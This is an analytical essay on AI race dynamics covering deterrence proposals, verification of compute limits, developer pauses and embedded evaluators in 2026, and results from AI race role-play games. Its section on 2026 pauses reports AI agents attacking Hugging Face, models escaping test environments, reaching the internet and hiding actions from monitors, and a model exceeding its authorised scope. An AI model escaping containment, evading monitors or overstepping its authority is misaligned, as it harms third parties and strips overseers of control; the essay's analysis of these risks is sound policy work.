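In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to keep the peace, an idea they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argued that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, so each would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to endanger its survival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea but accept that it needs stabilising measures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning (corrupting models so that they fail) to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. If the threat worked, states would avoid provocative projects and nobody would have to carry it out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025)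 points out that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, while in a race each side tries to slow only its rival.

MAIM addresses both the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI and the fear that the rival will dominate. A power limit makes the threat more credible in one respect, because a state has a strong reason to act if it thinks a rival's next step could kill that state's own people.

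The main difficulty is knowing when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also treats a clearly communicated red line as a condition of deterrence, and concludes that the MAIM proposal in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stability. A known power limit would be a natural red line. But nobody has measured one, limits can differ between systems, and an operator can cross one by running more copies of a system in the same buildings, which satellites would not detect.

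False alarms would be common. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of making a dangerous advance in any month, and that intelligence services detect 90% of such advances but raise a false alarm in 5% of months without one. About 85% of their alarms would then be false. A state that attacked at every alarm would mostly attack projects that posed no immediate danger, but if it waited for proof, it might act too late.

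Mazarr raises further objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so MAIM's threat isn't credible. A state might also race ahead, hoping to become too strong to attack. Each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia, and Mazarr thinks this would be more dangerous than the Cold War, since peace would depend on both sides being ready to attack first rather than on their being able to retaliate after an attack.

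Better defences against sabotage wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk of war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that stability would require each side to be able to monitor and sabotage the other's projects well enough. *Against racing to AGI* says that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

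If alignment depends on power, sabotage has an additional risk. Suppose one state secretly corrupts its rival's training data to weaken the model. If this also damages the model's alignment, the power limit falls, and the rival may exceed it by running the model at a level that used to be safe. Destroying a data centre is more provocative, but it reduces the rival's power.

### How likely preventive attacks are

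RAND researchers have mostly concluded that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that push states towards preventive war and applied them to AGI. According to the abstract of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of their study, the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They found that states would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly they already had on AGI than to prevent one from forming.

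A power limit makes an AGI monopoly less valuable, because the state that holds it can use only part of its system's power. That state therefore has less reason to fight to keep the monopoly for its own sake. But it may also believe that its own system is safe and its rivals' won't be. As in Tan's account of the race to deploy, this belief gives the state another reason to attack first, and it could describe the attack to itself and others as a safety measure.

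Mueller identifies three ways to discourage an attack on an AI project. A state can protect the project, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival that peace is better than war. These approaches can conflict, because secrecy helps protect a data centre but alarms the rival, while the openness that would reassure the rival also shows it where to strike. Threats of retaliation work poorly against untraceable cyberattacks. Reassurance matters most when a rival thinks it is about to lose everything. Mueller's example is Japan, which began a disastrous war out of desperation in 1941. He adds that China might not want to attack at all, because it could let American companies do the expensive research and then copy the results.

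Mazarr's own proposal relies more on resilience. He wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence about each other's progress, keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind, and prepare their societies for accidents and misuse. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one side control. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, and say they aim neither to win the race nor to restrict its pace.

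If the danger rises gradually and the early accidents are survivable, resilience is sensible and cheaper than constant readiness for war. Resilience helps much less if a rival crosses a limit beyond which nobody recovers. Stronger infrastructure and dispersed data centres might protect a country from a missile strike or a cyberattack, but not from a disaster that kills everyone.

### What past arms races suggest

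Historians and political scientists have long argued about whether arms races cause wars. In a 1979 study, Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. He found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71. In 1983, Paul Diehl found a much weaker link. Only a quarter of the disputes in his data that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and about three-quarters of the wars began without one. The findings differed partly because Wallace had divided the world wars into many separate pairs of states, so a few large wars counted many times.

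Later work on long-standing rivals still supports some connection between arms races and war. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2005 study by Gibler, Rider and Hutchison for the claim that arms races can cause conflict. It is hard to tell how much of the connection is causal, because states that expect a war tend to arm for it.

The historical record is a reason to take the danger of war seriously, but it can't provide a probability of war in an AGI race. Most of the arms races studied were over ships, guns and soldiers, which rarely threatened the country that owned them. A state that feared a rival's battleships had no reason to fear that the rival would lose control of them and destroy both countries. These studies therefore provide some evidence about how the fear of domination affects the risk of war, but almost none about the effect of fearing that a rival will build AI too powerful to stay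 aligned.

### What an agreement could measure

In the worked example, an agreement can prevent war only if it both limits how much stronger the rival becomes and makes the rival unlikely to overshoot the safety limit.

Inspectors can't measure power directly, but they can measure some of what goes into it. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites could see. Inspectors could also rely on whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into the chips. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Brundage recommends compute accounting. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so a country that declares how it used its chips can show that little computing capacity is left for anything else. Brundage calls the unexplained remainder "dark compute".

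How much dark compute is acceptable depends on what the agreement forbids. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and accounts for 98% of them, leaving 20,000 unexplained. If a forbidden training run takes 100,000 chips for three months, the country would need fifteen months to complete it in secret on the unexplained chips. But if eight chips can run ten agents at once, those 20,000 chips could immediately run 25,000 agents, about 35 times as many as attacked Hugging Face. Chip accounting that is accurate enough to enforce a limit on training may therefore be far too loose to enforce a limit on the number of agents. It also doesn't measure how much access or autonomy those agents have.

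Better software would loosen any such agreement over time. If developers halve the computing needed for each task every year, a fixed cap on chips allows twice as much work after one year and eight times as much after three. A cap that at first kept systems safely below the power limit could later allow systems above it, so the parties would have to keep lowering the cap or show that the limit had risen.

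Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, believe that AI as a whole is in a "dead zone" for arms control. States can use the same systems for civilian and military purposes, and both uses run through the whole economy. Inspectors would have to look so closely that they would learn military and commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on earlier research by Vaynman and her co-authors and agree about AI in general, but think superintelligence is an exception because its development would look different from ordinary commercial work and no economy would depend on it yet.

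Their optimism is reasonable for a ban on building superintelligence, but less so for a limit on how much power operators give a system they already have. An AI company might run the same model on the same chips for customers in the morning and for its own research in the afternoon, with only the research exceeding the limit. An agreement would be easier to verify if it capped the size of training runs and data centres well below the estimated limit, much as Aguirre proposes.

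Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware or watermarks, rather than limit AI itself. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. Making military AI recognisable could help states judge each other's military strength, which would reduce the private information that leads to war. The agreement would do little about a civilian system that crosses its power limit inside a research laboratory.

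Inspection also makes a country easier to attack, because an attacker could use a full list of its data centres to choose targets. Mazarr advises states to hide, disperse and duplicate parts of their AI infrastructure, which makes chips hard to count. Countries that want both resilience and an agreement could disperse their data centres but declare how much computing each contains, or let inspectors check a random sample without publishing the locations. They would still have to give up some secrecy.

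### How to deal with cheating

Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of detecting a secret project. They would then have a 49% chance of finding it within three months, 74% within six months and 93% within a year. That could be quite good against a project that takes a year to become dangerous, but nearly useless against a developer that crosses the limit in a day by running more copies. The parties need a way to prevent such fast breaches, such as chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission.

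Brundage suggests making access to advanced chips and cloud computing depend on compliance, with remote deactivation if a country breaks the rules or leaves the agreement. Other penalties could include tariffs, visa bans, trade embargoes and, in extreme cases, the threat of military action. Unlike a preventive attack, he says, this threat would apply only to a confirmed violation of standards set in advance. A country that knows what will trigger an attack can avoid doing it, but may never feel safe if a rival could attack based on guesses. The threat would have the same credibility problems as MAIM if the violator had nuclear weapons.

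Yudkowsky has argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even one belonging to a country outside the agreement. Katzke and Futerman think such enforcement would rarely be necessary. They see the situation as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. Verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect, and each year of compliance would build more trust.

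The 11% depends on racing alone being much worse than mutual restraint, which is plausible for a full attempt to build superintelligence. A state that only slightly exceeds an agreed cap faces a different choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small breach gives a state an advantage worth 5 units and adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would do it 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 1 unit, so cheating is worth 4. If inspectors catch half of such breaches, the penalty must exceed 8 units to deter them. Without the shared danger it would have to exceed 10, so the danger lowers the required penalty by only a fifth. If the breach added five percentage points to the risk, the expected harm would cancel the whole advantage and no penalty would be needed.

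A shared danger can therefore make both states want an agreement without making either keep it. They may also disagree about the risk. If one state thinks the same breach adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, it has to lose almost 10 from the penalty to be deterred. The parties would therefore have to set penalties high enough to deter whichever state thinks a breach is least dangerous.

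## How developers and governments have behaved, in practice and in exercises

No treaty yet punishes a developer for running a system above its power limit, so in 2026 restraint had to come from the developers themselves, public pressure or national law. The year was a fair test of arms-race models, because the leading companies had accidents, faced close rivals and had a great deal of money at stake.

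### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The leader in Armstrong's model behaves similarly, taking only as much care as its lead allows. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that expects its rival to keep racing likewise benefits from slowing down alone only if it is clearly ahead. Competition best explains the change, because the new condition concerns Anthropic's position in the race, not the danger of its models.

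The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

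That last condition keeps two careful companies from weakening each other's safeguards, since neither may fall below the other. But it lets the least careful developer determine how far the others can go. If three companies had safeguards rated 9, 8 and 2 on an invented scale, the first two could in principle lower theirs to just above 2. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

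Policies like these are evidence of what companies expect to do under pressure. Their actions in the second half of 2026 are better evidence, and somewhat more encouraging.

### Pauses after failures

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or held back work at least four times between August and October.

| What the developer did | What had gone wrong | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
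| Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments | Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems | Several weeks |
| OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, from 20 September |
| OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests | For good, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |

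A technical failure best explains all four. There is no record of a regulator ordering any of them, and competition was a reason to carry on. Public pressure surely mattered after the attack on Hugging Face, but it explains less about the September pause, which followed an escape that outsiders might never have noticed. OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to cancel the release, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its authority, and it might well have held the model back without any fear of catastrophe.

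During its September pause in training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

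Outside checks on the repairs were incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review of OpenAI earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

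In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm above the safety threshold pauses until safety research catches up. OpenAI paused for 11 days, until its engineers had closed the containment gaps they knew about. This overhaul was useful and went much further than deleting the agents' messages in July. But engineers can improve containment without learning why the agents keep looking for ways out, and 11 days is very little time to investigate that.

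The pauses probably did little to weaken OpenAI's position. If a rival's capability doubles every four months, an 11-day stop would let it gain about 6% on a developer that made no progress in that time, and 25 days, the combined length of OpenAI's two training pauses, would let it gain about 15%. The real loss must have been smaller, because the August pause covered only some of OpenAI's training. The cancelled release seems to have delayed OpenAI's next public model by about a month. A company can show this much restraint without falling far behind, even in a close race, so these cases don't show what it would do if a pause put its lead at risk.

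They also provide little evidence of how rivals respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect other firms to slow down when one commits to a safer course, while in Armstrong's model the runner-up takes the chance to overtake. Anthropic's pause came at about the same time as OpenAI's August pause, which looks like the response Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect, but each company was reacting to its own accident.

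OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. A rival that matched the September pause and relied on OpenAI's announcements would have waited 22 days too long, twice the length of the pause. That is a long delay when each firm slows down only because it can see that the other has.

### The call to pace the frontier

The most prominent appeal for restraint came from Anthropic's chief executive. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He argued that a swarm of more capable but similarly misaligned agents could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a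 network of hijacked computers.

This is very close to Yudkowsky's 2021 claim. The agents' aims stay the same, and the system becomes dangerous because it can do more.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. Companies would not have to halt training. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. With today's models, he believes, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he is claiming that the threshold now rises fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

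His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the other two depend on other companies and governments.

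The plan also depends on staying ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei doesn't want any slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader gives up its advantage in return for safety, but Amodei wants to keep the advantage and gain the safety. That may be sensible for the United States, but it gives China much less reason to join.

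Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to bring in evaluators with the same kind of access. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. If alignment depends on how much power a model has, holding it back leaves much of the danger in place, because a developer can run far more copies of an unreleased model than any customer would. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns.

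Two months later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the MAIM proposal, sounded more worried than Zuckerberg. He wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

The leaders of competing companies may have asked for a slower race because a common rule could benefit them all, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest. They may also have been responding to pressure from staff. Researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly that AI threatened human existence, and Amodei's essay echoes the title of *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of the leading laboratories. A more cynical explanation is money. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a possible share offering, and that xAI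 had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. A reputation for care might help to sell shares, but telling investors that a company's product could destroy the internet within a year might put them off.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would pace the frontier as a whole. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

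Amodei also describes how competition can improve safety. When new recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. It's plausible for practices that staff can see and that cost little. It should work less well for slowing development, because a rival that also slows down gives up revenue, and one that doesn't may win the race. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

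Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders have no good way to check this. METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic, so whatever the company gave up hadn't slowed it down overall. That doesn't make Amodei a hypocrite, because most of the year METR's measurement covers came before his first essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic complaint that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

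### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the part of the plan that companies have started to carry out. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Under the terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what they cover.

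Embedding evaluators in AI companies changes what outsiders can learn. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. An outsider who tests a finished model can't discover how many copies the company runs internally or what they have access to. An embedded evaluator might, and so could in principle check whether a company is keeping to a limit on power, as well as the quality of a model.

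Anthropic makes redactions to protect commercial secrets, such as details of its computing and training. Hiding these details may also make the race safer, since rivals can't tell how close they are. But the same details can help the public judge the danger, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on its research removed much of that evidence.

Negotiations over these terms were difficult. CNA cites a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Competition weakened scrutiny here even though the companies did not choose to develop faster.

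OpenAI only partly kept the promise of employee-level access for outside assessors that Altman made on 12 September. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to act, but says the arrangement falls short of the access Altman pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord, which are weaker than Altman's pledge, and did not mention the pledge.

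Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and nobody outside the company can easily tell who is right. Either way, the dispute could make other employees more careful about what they say. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help.

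Financial ties between evaluators and laboratories create a further problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic will pay directly and that already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that anyone doing this work should have no other significant business with the laboratory. Anthropic itself lists independence as something a good evaluator needs. Accenture has more to lose than METR if its findings displease Anthropic, though it may still do excellent work.

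Public pressure best explains why the evaluators arrived. Competition for a good reputation explains why OpenAI promised to match Anthropic, and possibly also why it delivered less once attention had moved on. Neither company gave up any lead, because hosting six evaluators doesn't slow down a laboratory. The exchange shows that one company's commitment can lead its closest rival to make a similar one within a day or so, at least when the commitment requires little sacrifice. Mutual pacing would need the same kind of response to a commitment that requires much more.

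### What governments did

Donald Trump refused to slow down, answering Amodei's proposal with "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In Roussel's model, this means he valued victory very highly relative to the harm of losing control, which is the belief most likely to keep a state racing. Fear among developers and the public doesn't make a pause stable if a state's leaders don't share it.

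On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". The advantage of a common promise over separate ones is that no signatory loses ground by keeping it if the others do too. But auditors need a standard to check a company against, and the companies still have considerable control over what auditors see. Public concern after a summer of accidents explains the accord better than law does, and a voluntary promise also suited an administration that didn't want to legislate. The accord probably didn't make anyone lose a lead.

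Some legislators want much more, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who has called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, has opened an inquiry into the whole industry. Law may eventually matter a great deal, but by the end of November it had done little to restrain the leading developers.

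The record between states is slightly better than Trump's words suggest. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that it was due to meet by November. On 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the work had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, and Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

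Trump and Xi met again later that month in China. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, again citing Bessent, that they agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. (The administration now uses "SI", for superintelligence, to mean AI in general.) No written statement included this agreement. On the same trip, Trump called the technology almost completely good and said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it.

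Neither the dialogue nor the leaders' meeting produced a reported limit on how powerful a system may become, but the measures discussed are still worth having. A warning channel makes one state less likely to mistake the other's runaway agents for an attack. Shared testing methods could help both sides estimate their power limits, and a government can share them without slowing its own AI development. The rule about military decisions would restrict autonomy, which is part of power. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An unwritten understanding is unlikely to hold up well under that pressure.

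The two states are talking because they fear accidents, but competition has kept them from agreeing on much. Neither government has given up any of its position for the sake of the dialogue. Washington still restricts sales of its best chips to China, although it licenses some. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Chip restrictions could make the race safer by giving American developers a lead large enough that they could use some of it to be more careful. The restrictions could also leave China, like Roussel's laggard, with no chance of winning unless it cuts corners.

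### Simulated races

In the models, the most important choice comes when one competitor is about to deploy a system that could decide the whole race. Nobody has faced that choice yet, so researchers have simulated it through role-play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes the first structured version of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play the governments and companies developing AI. The game's designers had run 30 events by then and hoped it would help identify the critical decisions. They later adapted it for online play.

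*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and one large technology company from each country. The teams try to develop "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn represents two years, during which a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects. The teams choose at the same time and can keep their choices secret. When a team deploys a radically transformative system, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

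Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI. Groups such as university courses, think tanks, insurance companies and AI companies arranged the other 38, usually with 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and these players knew the arguments for caution.

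In the games, the teams playing companies almost always tried to outpace each other when research was public. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it until the last moment. Players stole models or research secrets in most games. In quite a few, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying, much as Katzke and Futerman would expect. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity secretly broke the agreement.

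In the 43 games, no team delayed deploying its finished system because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. If the games were independent trials, a true rate of delay as high as 7% would be compatible with this result at 95% confidence. They were not independent, so 7% is only a rough upper limit.

In some games, players paused development before anyone reached artificial general intelligence, and they often avoided a catastrophe. States also tended to work together in the games that went well, and the facilitators think the best chance comes from building trust over years and from treaties with strict verification. The early pauses are consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms are more willing to wait when they are close to the safety threshold than when they are far above it. They also resemble the pauses of 2026,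 which came early and required little sacrifice.

A game can end badly even if the winner is careful. Several teams often reached the final technology in the same turn, and each then rolled separately for safety. One unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe was 64% with two systems and 51% with three. Similarly, if every developer must separately stay within a power limit, the chance that all of them do falls as the number of developers grows.

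There are good reasons not to take the results too literally. The three facilitators designed the game, decided what happened in it and helped write the study. They deliberately made progress fast and set up the game so that companies would outrun governments unless the governments acted early, so some of the racing resulted from the rules. The facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the games and otherwise relied on client reports and memory, so "almost always" and "quite a few" are impressions rather than counts. They also left out games that used a newer feature for exploring policies.

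The players know roughly when the game will end, so they have little reason to keep agreements near the end. Suppose breaking an agreement gains a team 3 points at once but loses it 1 point in every later turn. The team comes out ahead only if fewer than three turns remain after that. The players also face no real harm if their system turns out to be unsafe. Real leaders don't know when the contest will end, and they have to live with the consequences. Both differences should make them more careful than the players, though a leader who expected AGI to end the contest for good would be in much the same position as a team on its final turn.

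The games are also weak evidence about China. Players portrayed its government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, and the facilitators came to find a Chinese victory easier to accept if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. But most players were young, educated people from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. None of the in-person games took place in China.

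These exercises are most useful for finding out which situations tempt well-informed people to give up caution. The unanimous choice to deploy is therefore worth taking seriously, even if real developers would deploy less often. However, the game doesn't test what happens when alignment holds only up to a power limit, because it settles a system's safety at deployment, as most of the formal models do. To test this, the game would have to let the winners choose in each later turn how many copies to run and how much autonomy to give them, with a new dice roll for safety each time. It would also need to end at a moment the players couldn't predict.
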